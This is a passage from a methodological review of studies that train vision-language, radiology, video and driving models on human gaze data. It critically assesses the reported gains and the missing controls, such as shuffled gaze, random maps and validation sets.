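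These replies don't overturn the main finding of Shrestha and colleagues, that the gains HINT and SCR made on VQA-CPv2 are not evidence that training on human maps taught the networks to use the image. But VQA-CPv2 was a poor test of that ability, so human maps may still be useful even though they did no better than random ones there.

### Gaze as a guide for written reasoning

In November 2026, Sarch and colleagues reported an experiment with real eye tracking and a shuffled-gaze control. The 58 participants contributed 7,109 trials, of which 2,652 involved counting, 2,312 involved charts and 2,145 involved visual search. Participants could zoom in and mark things they had already counted or searched, so they had less to remember. The team used 6,411 trials for training and kept 698 for evaluation.

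The smaller model trained on the annotation model's reasoning was Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about eight billion parameters. Three of the six conditions used the rules for annotating fixations: a step for every fixation, steps for only some of them, or a loose guide that the annotation model could depart from. Sarch and colleagues call the model trained with the loose guide the Gaze-Guided Reasoner. A fourth condition combined the raw fixations with people's speech. In the two control conditions, the annotation model either received no fixations or received fixations from other trials and wrote a step for each one.

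The table gives average accuracy on six public benchmarks, two each for charts, counting and search. It also shows how well the points in the model's reasoning predicted where people had looked, in bits per fixation. Zero means the points did no better than a prediction spread evenly over the image, and each extra bit means the places people fixated were twice as likely under the prediction. Predicting each person's fixations from other people's gave 1.97 bits. The last two columns show results after a further stage of reinforcement learning, which did not use gaze.

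| Training text | Accuracy | Gaze match | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Gaze match after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5% | 0.46 | – | – |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 | 68.8% | 0.99 |
| Every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 | 65.3% | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8% | 0.01 | – | – |
| Some fixations | 62.8% | 0.82 | 67.3% | 0.99 |
| Loose guide | 65.3% | 0.84 | 68.8% | 1.15 |
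| Loose guide, shuffled | 63.4% | 0.68 | – | – |
| Fixations and speech | 50.2% | 0.96 | 63.3% | 1.02 |

Requiring a step for every fixation produced a model that pointed where people looked, but this did not make its answers more accurate. When the model was trained on fixations from the wrong trials, its match with human gaze vanished and its accuracy stayed the same. Both versions were far less accurate than the one trained without gaze. Learning to look back at things as people do tended to make a model repeat steps in a loop.

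Part of this deficit may come from how the training text was written rather than from the strictness of the rules. For the two stricter rules, the annotation model worked in three stages, first describing each fixated place, then judging its relevance and finally writing the reasoning. For the loose guide and the version without gaze, it wrote the reasoning in one stage.

The fairest test of gaze compares the loose guide with no gaze, since both used the one-stage method. Training without gaze raised accuracy by 8.7 points over the original model, and adding gaze raised it by another 1.1, so most of the improvement came from the annotation model's reasoning. Gaze helped mostly in visual search, where accuracy was 52.9% with gaze and 49.9% without. On charts, the model trained with gaze did slightly worse (74.6% against 75.1%).

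It is unclear how far to trust a difference of 1.1 points. Sarch and colleagues report small error margins, but these come from running each trained model three times on the benchmarks. They don't include the variation from retraining the models with a different random start. After reinforcement learning, both models scored 68.8%.

Shuffling the fixations for the loose guide lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.4%, so the model benefited from the right gaze. But the shuffled version scored 0.8 points below the version without gaze, which suggests that wrong fixations did some harm. Comparing real gaze only with shuffled gaze would have put the benefit of real gaze at 1.9 points instead of 1.1.

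Gaze had a more lasting effect on where the model pointed. After reinforcement learning, the model trained with gaze as a loose guide matched human fixations better than the one trained without gaze (1.15 bits against 0.99). It also pointed more accurately. GPT-6.1 Sol, a larger model, judged one random point per question from each model's reasoning on 1,500 questions. It rated 84.1% of the points as on or near their target with gaze training and 79.8% without. It also judged that the image supported the accompanying claim for 74.9% of the points with gaze training and 70.5% without.

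Two people checked 100 of these outputs, and each agreed with the judge about the point's position 90% of the time. Most points were on target, so two careless raters would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.53 for one person and 0.56 for the other. The comparison also lacks a shuffled version, so it doesn't show whether better pointing required the right fixations.

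The two models were equally accurate but reasoned differently. Compared with the original model, the one trained without gaze was much more likely to check a result it had already reached (up 25.7 percentage points), while the one trained with gaze was less likely to (down 6.6 points). The model trained with gaze more often broke the task into steps and used landmarks to navigate the image. Some users might value reasoning whose claims they can check against the image.

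The model trained without gaze in either stage also became more human-like after reinforcement learning, with its match rising from 0.71 to 0.99 bits. Some of the agreement between people and models must come from the task, since counting boats requires finding them.

Sarch and colleagues repeated the first training stage with two other small models, Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL-7B. The loose guide again did best (43.6% and 62.0%), ahead of choosing some fixations (41.4% and 60.0%) and using them all (36.6% and 55.4%). Neither repeat included a version without gaze, so the results support the loose guide over the strict ones but don't show whether gaze itself helps. The team did not train a large model, and a stronger model might already point accurately enough to gain little from gaze.

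### Large gains without a shuffled control

Pani and Yang report much larger gains from gaze in egocentric video. From a few seconds of video, their models described either what the person was doing or would do next. Training penalized the distance between the models' attention and human gaze. The videos came from about 33 hours of Ego4D, a large collection of recordings from head-worn cameras.

The scores measure how similar in meaning a model's description is to a reference description written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. A score of 1 means a perfect match, but the scores are not accuracies. Gaze training raised the scores of all five models tested, by 0.089 to 0.105 for predicting the next activity and by 0.049 to 0.069 for describing the current one. On EGTEA+, a set of cooking videos that the models had not trained on, most of the gains were only slightly smaller.

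Pani and Yang ran several controls on one of the models, OpenFlamingo, which had to predict the next activity. The model scored 0.6525 without gaze and 0.7505 with it. Adding extra attention layers but no gaze gave 0.6701, so the new layers explain only a small part of the gain. Drawing the gaze onto the video frames gave 0.6873, and supplying the gaze coordinates as text gave 0.7021.

In a separate experiment, the model kept the added attention block but the weight of the gaze penalty was set to zero, and it scored 0.6317. This model seems almost the same as the one with extra layers, yet their scores differ by 0.038. Differences of that size may therefore reflect details of training, but the gain from gaze is larger.

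The most puzzling result is how much OpenFlamingo's score depended on the number of gaze points in each target. With a single point per frame, it scored 0.6512, no better than without gaze, and with a narrower blur around that point it scored 0.6211. Pooling six points over 200 milliseconds raised the score to 0.7505. That is about the length of one fixation, so the extra points would often have been close to the first. Pani and Yang suggest that a single point is too noisy, especially if the eye was moving at the time. The target's size and shape may also matter more than its exact position.

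Training on shuffled gaze would help decide between these explanations, but Pani and Yang don't report such a run, or one with random maps or the average gaze map. A fixed map that favours the middle of the frame might produce some of the same gain. Given the HINT results, the size of the gain isn't evidence against this.

Their closest experiment to such a control used predicted gaze. They trained with maps from an existing gaze predictor on a different Ego4D task, predicting the next object a person will touch. A measure of detection accuracy rose from 22.13 to 25.01. The gain on that task therefore didn't require recorded gaze, though the experiment doesn't show whether recorded gaze would have done better.

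Pani and Yang also tested whether gaze training reduces hallucination, the description of things that are not in the video. In a blind comparison of 200 examples, 41 descriptions from the original model and 28 from the gaze-trained model contained clear hallucinations. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. The result is promising, but the sample is too small to be conclusive.

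### Controls for a gaze-training experiment

The experiments above suggest eight checks for anyone who wants to claim that gaze improved a model.

| Control | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled gaze | Train with gaze from other images | Whether the model needed gaze for the right image |
| Random maps | Train with random values | Whether any disturbance to training gives the same gain |
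| Inverted gaze | Favour the places people ignored | Whether the direction of the signal matters |
| Automatic maps | Use an average map, a gaze predictor or an annotation model without gaze | Whether anyone needed to record gaze |
| Training accuracy | Report it beside test accuracy | Whether the gain came with a poorer fit to the training data |
| Separate validation set | Choose all settings on data outside the test | Whether tuning to the test inflated the score |
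| Equal annotation cost | Spend the same money on other labels | Whether gaze was worth collecting |
| Changed data | Change the evidence so that the correct answer changes | Whether the model uses the evidence |

Shuffled gaze maps keep people's general habits, such as looking near the middle, which random maps lack. If shuffled gaze beats random maps, those habits are useful to the model. If real gaze beats shuffled gaze, the model also gained from where people looked in the particular image. Each version should have its own search for the best penalty weight, because a weight chosen for real gaze may be a poor one for random maps.

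Shuffling works best when the model can tolerate a wrong map. In Sarch and colleagues' experiment, the annotation model had to write about the fixations it received, so wrong fixations could spoil the training text. Experiments like this also need a version without gaze, because otherwise the harm from shuffling will look like a benefit of real gaze.

The validation set needs care when the common answers in the test differ from those in the training data. A developer who chooses settings on the test data can end up selecting the model that has best forgotten the old answers. Choosing them on ordinary training questions can favor a model that still relies on those answers, as Ross and colleagues warned. A third set, with its own shift in common answers, avoids both problems. Sarch and colleagues kept their six benchmarks separate, but they used the same 698 trials to choose the best version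 of each model and to measure its match with human gaze. They chose by accuracy, so any distortion of the gaze scores is probably small.

Even when gaze data helps, it may not be worth the cost. Sarch and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour, while the version without gaze needed no participants. A developer could have spent the same money on more questions or more generated reasoning. Choosing between these options requires a comparison like the one by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, in which about seven X-rays with gaze were worth one with drawn ellipses.

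Testing a model on changed data gives the most direct evidence that it uses what it looks at, but only if the model can't do well by guessing. VQA-CPv2 changes how often each answer occurs, which was not enough to rule out guessing. Replacing a cat in the image with a dog while keeping the question the same is a stricter test, because a model that ignores the animal can't detect that the answer has changed.

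## Results in radiology

Most studies that train medical imaging models on gaze data report higher accuracy, but it is hard to tell whether the gaze data caused the improvement. The test sets are small, the comparison models trained without gaze data are often weak, and some models still receive a radiologist's gaze data during testing.

### Early results

In 2021, Saab and colleagues trained a network to predict both the diagnosis and statistics of a radiologist's gaze. Beckmann and Risse credit them with showing that this can improve chest X-ray classification.

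A year later, Wang and colleagues published *Follow My Eye*, a study of networks that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe). Two radiologists supplied 100 gaze maps, all for knees of grade 1 or higher. The team trained three networks on sets of 200 to 1,000 images, with and without a penalty for departing from the gaze maps, and tested them on 1,000 images from other patients. The penalty raised accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by an average of 3.2 percentage points.

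At least one of those gains is uncertain. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained on 1,000 images and 100 gaze maps, has an accuracy of 64.9% in one table and 61.7% in another. Without gaze maps its accuracy was 61.6%, so the gain was either 3.3 points or 0.1. Increasing the number of gaze maps from 100 to 200 didn't reliably help. It raised accuracy with 600 and 800 training images but lowered it with 400 and 1,000.

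Wang and colleagues also found that gaze narrowed the gap between training and validation accuracy. They conclude that gaze keeps the network from memorizing whole images. But a penalty can have that effect even when the maps are wrong, as it did with random maps in question answering. The joint is also in nearly the same place in every knee X-ray, so a single average map might have worked just as well. They compared gaze with drawn boxes, but not with random or average maps.

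Recording gaze took the radiologists 31% to 60% less time than drawing boxes, depending on the grade, and the resulting accuracy was similar. With 400 training images, for example, accuracy was 54.4% with 100 boxes and 54.2% with 100 gaze maps.

Ma and colleagues reported a larger gain in 2022 with EG-ViT, the transformer that hides image patches the radiologist did not look at. They tested how well it distinguished normal tissue, benign masses and malignant masses on INbreast, a public set of 410 mammograms. EG-ViT scored 92.77%, compared with 83.13% for a transformer of the same size without gaze data. But ResNet-101, a larger convolutional network, reached 92.07% without gaze data. On the test set of about 83 images, EG-ViT classified about 77 correctly, compared with 69 for the plain transformer and 76 for the smaller ResNet-50. Transformers tend to do poorly with so few training images.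 Gaze data may have compensated for that weakness, but using a ResNet instead would have done so too.

The way Ma and colleagues prepared the mammograms also made the task easier. When an image contained a mass, they cropped the image around it, and in the test set they centred the mass. They cropped normal images at random. A random crop is more likely to include the black background beyond the breast, so the cropping may have created a shortcut.

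EG-ViT's score depended heavily on how Ma and colleagues turned gaze into a mask. Keeping the 49 most-viewed patches, wherever they were, gave 92.77%. Keeping a compact square of 49 patches around the most-viewed point gave 79.52%, worse than using no mask. Ma and colleagues suggest that the square cut off other places the radiologist had examined.

Masks of the same size made from Grad-CAM heatmaps instead of gaze left accuracy at 83.13%. This result is the study's best evidence that gaze contributed something, because it shows that hiding three quarters of the patches doesn't help by itself. Masks made from another patient's gaze would have been a stricter comparison.

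In detecting pneumothorax on the SIIM-ACR images, EG-ViT, which uses gaze data, raised accuracy from 81.20% to 85.60%. Always answering "no pneumothorax" would be correct for about 77% of the images. The AUC, which can't be raised by simply favoring the more common answer, was 0.741 with gaze data and 0.745 without it.

Ma and colleagues say that EG-ViT corrects shortcut learning. To support this, they inspected Grad-CAM heatmaps for all 410 mammograms by hand and judged EG-ViT's significantly better in 264 cases. The heatmap had moved away from a shortcut in 151 of these and had become stronger on the correct area in the other 113. They don't report how many heatmaps got worse, or whether the judges knew which model produced each heatmap. Even a fair count would not show that the diagnosis no longer depended on the background.

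### A benchmark score chosen on the test images

Later studies often compare models on the Karargyris recordings, where the task is to distinguish normal chests, pneumonia and heart failure. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2023) report a much-cited score of 83.18% on this task in *GazeGNN*. Their network treats image patches as points in a graph and adds the total fixation time on each patch to that patch's features. This takes less than a second per image, compared with about ten seconds if a gaze map has to be made first, so they propose running the network while a radiologist reads. They also retrained older methods for comparison, and the one by Saab and colleagues scored 78.50%.

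The saved network was the version that did best on the test images during training. Accuracy fluctuates during training, so the highest test score partly reflects luck. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 107 images, where a single image changes accuracy by almost one percentage point. The usual safeguard is to choose the version using separate validation images and to use the test images only once.

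Beckmann and Risse retrained GazeGNN and scored both it and their own model, FixationFormer, both ways. In FixationFormer's cross-attention version, image patches use information from the fixations, and in its two-way version, the fixations also use information from the patches.

| Model | Accuracy when chosen on test images | Accuracy when chosen on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| GazeGNN, original study | 83.18% | – |
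| GazeGNN, reproduction | 82.94% | 71.02% |
| FixationFormer, cross-attention | 87.96% | 84.11% |
| FixationFormer, two-way | 85.78% | 82.80% |

The reproduction nearly matched the original score under the original rules, so the code was probably not at fault. Its score was 12 points lower with a validation set. The 71.02% is an average over five runs with a standard deviation of 5.36 points, so individual runs differed widely.

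Luck may not explain the whole drop. Setting aside validation images can leave fewer for training, and a small validation set can lead to the selection of a poor version of an unstable network. FixationFormer lost only three to four points under the same change. Whatever the cause, scores from studies that used test images to choose a version of the network should not be compared with scores from studies that did not, yet later papers routinely print 83.18% in the same table as their own results.

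### Gaze compared with better pretraining

FixationFormer, published in March 2026, is the most informative of these studies because Beckmann and Risse also trained models on the images alone and on the gaze alone. Their image encoder was pretrained to match chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with the accompanying reports, excluding the images used in the experiments. They repeated the experiment with an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The table gives test accuracy.

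| Input | Pretraining | Karargyris | SIIM-ACR | REFLACX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze only | None | 60.00% | 79.20% | 50.62% |
| Images only | Chest X-rays | 81.50% | 86.32% | 64.91% |
| Images and gaze, cross-attention | Chest X-rays | 84.11% | 84.96% | 70.06% |
| Images and gaze, two-way | Chest X-rays | 82.80% | 86.40% | 68.06% |
| Images only | Photographs | 64.49% | 79.20% | 59.68% |
| Images and gaze, cross-attention | Photographs | 72.90% | 82.80% | 61.28% |
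| Images and gaze, two-way | Photographs | 63.55% | 80.00% | 58.08% |

On the Karargyris set, pretraining on X-rays instead of photographs raised the image-only score by 17 points, to 81.50%. Saab's gaze method reached only 78.50% in the GazeGNN comparison, even though the models in that comparison were probably chosen on the test images. Adding gaze to the better encoder raised its score by another 2.6 points, or about three test images. A hospital with a large archive of X-rays and reports could get most of the improvement without an eye tracker.

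Differences in the strength of the image-only model help explain why studies disagree about the benefit of gaze. On the Karargyris set, cross-attention to gaze added 8.4 points when the encoder was pretrained on photographs, more than three times the gain with X-ray pretraining. Studies that start from a general-purpose encoder will therefore tend to find a larger benefit. Beckmann and Risse conclude that gaze helps more with the weaker encoder, but the reverse was true on REFLACX, where gaze added 5.2 points with X-ray pretraining and only 1.6 with photograph pretraining.

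On SIIM-ACR, gaze data made no clear difference with the better encoder. The cross-attention model scored 1.4 points below the image-only model, and the two-way model scored 0.1 points above it. Repeated runs of the same model varied by more than a point.

FixationFormer processes gaze through a stack of extra layers that the image-only model lacks, so some of the gain could come from the layers rather than the gaze. Beckmann and Risse did not train the full model on fixations from other patients as a control, which would have kept the layers but removed the correct gaze.

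### When gaze carries the diagnosis

FixationFormer and GazeGNN both need a radiologist's gaze data for every image they classify, including the test images. A FixationFormer variant that used gaze data but no X-rays classified 60% of the Karargyris cases correctly, compared with 33% expected from guessing among three about equally common diagnoses. The fixations therefore contain some information about the radiologist's conclusion, so a higher score may partly reflect the radiologist's judgment rather than better image analysis by the model.

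The radiologist dictated a report while looking at the image. A radiologist who sees pneumonia is likely to return to the cloudy area while describing it, and one who sees a healthy chest may finish sooner. So the model can use both where the radiologist looked and how long the reading took.

Suppose a model can't tell pneumonia from heart failure in an image, but has learned that when a radiologist looks at the edge of the heart for a long time, the diagnosis is usually heart failure. Giving the model a radiologist's gaze data will raise its accuracy, even though it uses the image no better than before. It will also tend to repeat the radiologist's mistakes, and it will lose the improvement on images that no radiologist has read. A model that has learned from gaze data to look in better places keeps its improvement without gaze input.

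The results on the other two sets partly fit this explanation. For SIIM-ACR, the radiologists only decided whether there was a pneumothorax and did not dictate. The gaze-only model answered "no" every time, and gaze did not help the X-ray-pretrained model either. For REFLACX, the diagnostic labels came from the same radiologists as the gaze data, so the gaze may reveal the judgement the model has to predict. That set also showed the largest gain with X-ray pretraining. Its gaze-only score, 50.62%, is hard to interpret because some diagnoses are much more common than others, and Beckmann and Risse don't report the score from always choosing the most common one.

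On SIIM-ACR, adding gaze at test time raised the photograph-pretrained model from 79.20% to 82.80%, although the fixations alone had been useless for predicting the diagnosis. This result suggests that test-time gaze can do more than reveal the diagnosis. It may have helped this weaker model find the right part of the image.

Swapping gaze between patients with different diagnoses at test time would help separate what the model learns from the image from what it infers from the radiologist's gaze. If the model's answer follows the gaze to the wrong diagnosis, it is inferring the diagnosis from the gaze. To be useful alongside a radiologist, the model would also have to diagnose more accurately than that radiologist, who has already read the image. Beckmann and Risse report neither comparison.

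### Recorded, predicted and random maps

A model can avoid this problem by predicting the gaze map itself. In *Following the Diagnostic Trace*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built VCC-Net, which predicts where a radiologist would look and uses the prediction to select which image regions exchange information. They tested it on SIIM-ACR and on TB-Mouse, their own set of chest X-rays for detecting tuberculosis, for which they recorded a radiologist's mouse movements instead of eye movements. They also tried replacing the predicted maps with recorded or random ones.

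| Map given to the classifier | SIIM-ACR accuracy | TB-Mouse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.20% | 88.40% |
| Random | 82.40% | 90.85% |
| Recorded from radiologists | 86.00% | 91.32% |
| Predicted | 88.40% | 92.41% |
| Predicted and recorded | 88.80% | 92.64% |

On SIIM-ACR, recorded gaze did 3.6 points better than random maps, which did slightly worse than no maps. This is some of the better evidence in radiology that a model needed informative maps. On TB-Mouse, random maps raised accuracy by 2.5 points, and the radiologist's real mouse movements added only another 0.5, or about ten of the 2,200 test images. Without the random maps for comparison, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the radiologist's input, as with HINT in question answering.

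Random maps lack even the general pattern of looking at the lungs, so the comparison can't show whether the model needed gaze recorded on the same image. Wu and colleagues also don't say clearly whether the model received the recorded maps with the test images. If it did, the maps could have revealed some of the diagnosis to the model and raised the 86.00% result.

Predicted maps did better than recorded ones on both sets. Wu and colleagues attribute this to radiologists sometimes looking at harmless structures or missing a pneumothorax, and show examples. But the part of VCC-Net that predicts gaze also learns to predict the diagnosis, so its maps may highlight whatever helps classification, whether or not a radiologist would look there. This part also adds a second network, and every version with that network was trained on gaze. A version with the network but without gaze training would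 show how much the extra capacity contributes.

The choice of settings raises the same worry as in GazeGNN, because Wu and colleagues describe no validation set. They varied how strongly the map influences the connections between regions, and SIIM-ACR accuracy ranged from 83.2% to 88.4%. They report the highest of these accuracies as the study's main result.

### Pretraining and report writing

Two vision-language models from 2026 use gaze data during pretraining but do not need it afterward. Researchers usually score the models' reports with CheXbert, a program that detects which of 14 findings a report mentions. An F1 score then measures how well the findings in a model's report match those in the radiologist's.

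CoGaze, the model in *Seeing Like Radiologists*, trained on 240,422 chest X-ray images, with gaze recordings for only 1,711 cases (0.7%). When the team trained it only to match images with reports, its F1 score was 0.507. Adding the gaze loss raised the score to 0.522. The model received no gaze data when it wrote the reports, so gaze input at that stage can't explain the gain. But the gaze loss also uses transcripts of what the radiologists said, and this extra text could account for part of the gain. Training with the same transcripts but another patient's gaze would separate the effect of the gaze from that of the text.

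The complete model also learns to classify diseases, and its score rose with the number of gaze recordings:

| Cases with gaze | F1 score |
|---|---|
| 18 | 0.489 |
| 182 | 0.507 |
| 856 | 0.517 |
| 1,711 | 0.525 |

The steady rise suggests that the recordings and their transcripts helped. Yet the complete model with 18 recordings did worse than the simpler model with none (0.489 against 0.507). Either using so few recordings or adding the disease classification hurt performance, but the study includes no complete model without gaze data, so it is unclear which.

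The choice of loss function affected the score about as much as the gaze data did. The complete model scored 0.525 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, 0.513 with squared error, and 0.503 with a loss based on overlap. The last score is no better than that of the simpler model without gaze. Removing the patient's symptoms and medical history from the input lowered the score to 0.499, a larger change than the gaze loss made.

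GazeX, from *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, builds on the general vision-language model Qwen2-VL and was trained on 2,442 REFLACX recordings. It learned to predict gaze clusters, follow videos of radiologists' attention, and put shuffled frames of those videos back in order. Removing any one of these tasks lowered the quality of its reports, and removing the videos or the reordering task lowered it most.

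These ablations show that each task helped, but each task also pairs X-rays with radiologists' descriptions of findings, so removing one removes that pairing as well as the gaze data. The model had to restore the shuffled frames to their correct order, and the gaze still came from the right image, so the shuffled frames are not a shuffled-gaze control.

GazeX scored an F1 of 0.460 on reports for MIMIC-CXR images. *Seeing Like Radiologists* lists two models without gaze training at 0.505, though the two papers may calculate the score differently. GazeX matched radiologists' gaze more closely than a version of Qwen2-VL trained on boxes around that gaze. The horizontal positions of its gaze centres correlated with the radiologists' at 0.63, compared with 0.44 for Qwen2-VL. This shows that GazeX learned to predict gaze, one of its training goals, but not that the predictions improved its reports.

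### Gaze for a single finding

Some of the disappointing results may come from training on gaze from the whole reading instead of the part that concerns one finding. *From Complete Scanpaths to Finding-Level Gaze Targets in Chest Radiography* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different gaze maps locate individual findings, judged against the ellipses that REFLACX radiologists drew, for 987 findings in 398 patients. The table shows how often the map's highest point fell inside the ellipse, and how much the map overlapped with it (IoU).

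| Map | Highest point inside ellipse | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All gaze from the reading | 40.6% | 0.201 |
| Usual location of the finding, no gaze | 50.4% | 0.274 |
| Gaze around the sentence that mentions the finding | 62.1% | 0.277 |
| Timed gaze, usual location, and words such as "left" or "upper" | 78.9% | 0.355 |
| Fixation weights learned from ellipses | 82.5% | 0.358 |

Gaze from the whole reading was a worse guide to where a finding was than the finding's usual location, which requires no gaze data for the new patient. Training on whole-reading gaze may therefore give a model a poorer target than an average map of the finding's location would. Timed gaze was better at picking out a point inside the abnormality, but covered its area no better than the usual location did.

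Lee and colleagues also replaced each recording with recordings from other patients who had the same finding, described with the same location words. The share of the maps' highest points that lay inside the ellipse fell by 28 percentage points, so the correct patient's gaze contains a good deal of information about the abnormality's location. This control tested only the quality of the maps, and the team did not train a diagnostic model on them.

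The better maps relied on ellipses, the kind of annotation that gaze is supposed to replace, for both the usual locations and the learned weights. With only a tenth of the training patients, the learned weights did slightly worse than the simpler combination of timing, location and words.

These measurements fit the earlier experiment by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, in which finding-specific gaze helped a network locate abnormalities, whole-report gaze did not, and drawn ellipses helped most. The knee results from Wang and colleagues seem inconsistent with this, since gaze and drawn boxes worked about equally well. But the radiologists in that study were grading one disease in one joint, so there was little need to separate their gaze by finding. Wang and colleagues also measured grading accuracy, which may require less precise locations than outlining an abnormality.

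### Other hospitals and the wrong gaze

If gaze keeps models from learning shortcuts, its benefit should be clearest on images from another hospital.

| Study | Needs gaze at test time? | Tested on another hospital's data? | Control with wrong or substitute maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (knees) | No | No | None |
| Ma and colleagues (EG-ViT) | No | No | Masks from Grad-CAM |
| Beckmann and Risse (FixationFormer) | Yes | No | None |
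| Wu and colleagues (VCC-Net) | No | No | Random maps |
| *Seeing Like Radiologists* (CoGaze) | No | Yes | None |
| *Seeing Through Experts Eyes* (GazeX) | No | Yes | None |
| Lee and colleagues | No diagnostic model | No | Other patients' gaze |

None of the studies that trained a diagnostic model ran a shuffled-gaze control. Wang and colleagues split the knee images, which came from several centres, into training and test sets by patient, so images from the same centre could appear in both.

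CoGaze and GazeX both did well on outside data. Without further training, CoGaze detected tuberculosis in X-rays from Shenzhen with an AUC of 0.947, while EGMA, the earlier gaze-trained model, scored 0.404. But EGMA had pretrained only on the small set of images with gaze data, so the difference could reflect the amount of pretraining data. On the NIH images, after training on all the available labels, CoGaze had an AUC of 0.861, compared with 0.853 for the best model without gaze. After training on reports from Boston, GazeX had the highest CheXbert score of the models compared on X-rays from Indiana.

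None of these comparisons isolates the effect of gaze training, because the competing models also differ in design and training data. When both teams added or removed gaze training to measure its effect, they tested the models on images from the Boston hospital that had supplied the training data. The Shenzhen and Indiana results show that gaze-trained models can work elsewhere, but the same models might have done equally well there without gaze training.

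## Results in driving and robot control

Developers often train self-driving cars and robots by behavioural cloning, a form of imitation learning. They record an expert's camera view and actions, then train a network, called a policy, to predict the action from the view. The policy can learn to act on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, a weakness called causal confusion (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, 2019).

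They illustrate this with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a policy can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. When that policy drives, the light stays off because nobody has braked, and the car doesn't stop. A policy that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

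*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) states the problem in probabilities. In the recordings, P(brake | light on) is close to 1. If someone switched the light on by hand, the driver would be no more likely to brake than usual:

P(brake | do(light on)) = P(brake)

Here "do" means setting the light rather than observing it. Behavioural cloning learns the first probability, but a policy that drives needs the second.

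Testing a policy on more recordings doesn't expose the mistake, because the light predicts braking there too. De Haan and colleagues added a symbol showing the player's previous action to the video game Pong. A policy trained with the symbol predicted the expert's actions on new recordings better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite a driving experiment in which giving a policy the car's recent path improved its predictions but roughly doubled its collisions, from 3.38 to 6.49.

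Similar failures occur without an added symbol. A policy given the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one given earlier frames can learn to repeat its last action, which researchers call the copycat problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) still calls causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

Gaze might help a driving policy ignore misleading cues, because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian has usually looked at the pedestrian and not at the brake light. This only works if drivers seldom look at the misleading cue, and they also look at many irrelevant things. Gaze is less useful for cues with no particular location, such as the car's speed, which a policy can infer from motion across the whole image.

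### Two driving studies from 2019

The early driving studies used predicted gaze and tested only how well a model predicted recorded behaviour. In *Periphery-Fovea Multi-Resolution Driving Model guided by Human Attention* (2019), Xia, Kim and colleagues predicted a car's speed one second ahead from dashboard video. Their model processed the whole frame at a tenth of its width and height, then added two high-resolution patches. A network trained on the BDD-A gaze recordings selected their locations.

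The average speed error was 9.6 km/h without the patches, 11.2 with randomly placed patches and 9.4 with both patches at the centre of the frame. Placing them at the two highest points of the predicted gaze map lowered the error only slightly further, to 9.1, and those patches overlapped by 92% from one frame to the next. Choosing their locations at random, with probability proportional to predicted gaze, reduced the overlap to 32% and the error to 8.5.

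Varying the patches seems to have mattered as well as gaze. When Xia and colleagues flattened the predicted gaze distribution, so that the patches followed it much less closely, the error rose only to 8.7. Drawing varied patches from the average gaze map would have tested whether the model needed a separate gaze prediction for each frame. The improvement was larger in scenes where the driver had to react to pedestrians, which is encouraging, but the model never controlled a car.

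In *Human Visual Attention Prediction Boosts Learning & Performance of Autonomous Driving Agents*, Makrigiorgos, Shafti and colleagues (2019) recorded 2.7 hours of gaze from people using the CARLA driving simulator in virtual reality. They trained a network to predict this gaze and used its predicted gaze maps to darken parts of the images given to a driving policy.

| Images given to the policy | Average control error |
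|---|---|
| Original | 0.0153 |
| Masked with predicted gaze | 0.0168 |
| Partly darkened with predicted gaze | 0.0162 |
| Masked with the average gaze map | 0.0385 |
| Original and masked, in separate branches | 0.0114 |

The two-branch policy reduced the error by 25.5%, but it also had an extra image-processing branch. A control with the original image in both branches would have shown how much the extra branch contributed. The single-branch results are better evidence that predicted gaze selects useful areas, because masking with predicted gaze did little harm, while masking with the average map more than doubled the error.

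The policy learned to copy the actions of an automated driver that had direct access to the simulator's data. The predicted gaze showed where a person might look, not what the automated driver had used. Makrigiorgos and colleagues also compared the policies only on 150,000 saved simulator frames. As the Pong experiment showed, a lower error on saved frames need not mean better control.

### Recorded gaze in video games and simulated driving

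In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) trained policies to copy people's actions, using gaze recorded from the same people, and tested the policies by letting them act. They collected 1,160 minutes of play from 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA. For each frame, they combined current gaze with gaze from shortly before and after, making more distant moments fainter and more blurred. During training, they penalized the squared difference between this gaze map and the activity in the network's last convolutional layer, and the trained policy needs no gaze data to run.

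They also trained policies on a version of each game with an icon showing the previous action, as de Haan and colleagues had done. The table shows the average percentage gain over ordinary behavioural cloning across the 15 games.

| Method | Gain without icon | Gain with icon |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly hiding objects, no gaze (OREO) | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Predicting gaze as a side task (GRIL) | 5.2% | 12.8% |
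| Gaze-guided dropout (GMD) | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL and gaze-guided dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL's gain doubled when the icon was present, but OREO's did not, even though the two methods did equally well without it. This is consistent with the idea that gaze helps a policy avoid relying on the icon. The gains are more reliable than those from a single training run because Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight policies for every method and game and tested each with 100 random seeds.

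Averaged over the games, adding the icon still lowered GABRIL's score by about 22%, compared with about 30% for ordinary behavioural cloning. GABRIL's score fell in 14 of the 15 games. In DemonAttack it dropped from 1,122.7 to 436.7, a loss of 61%, compared with 64% for behavioural cloning.

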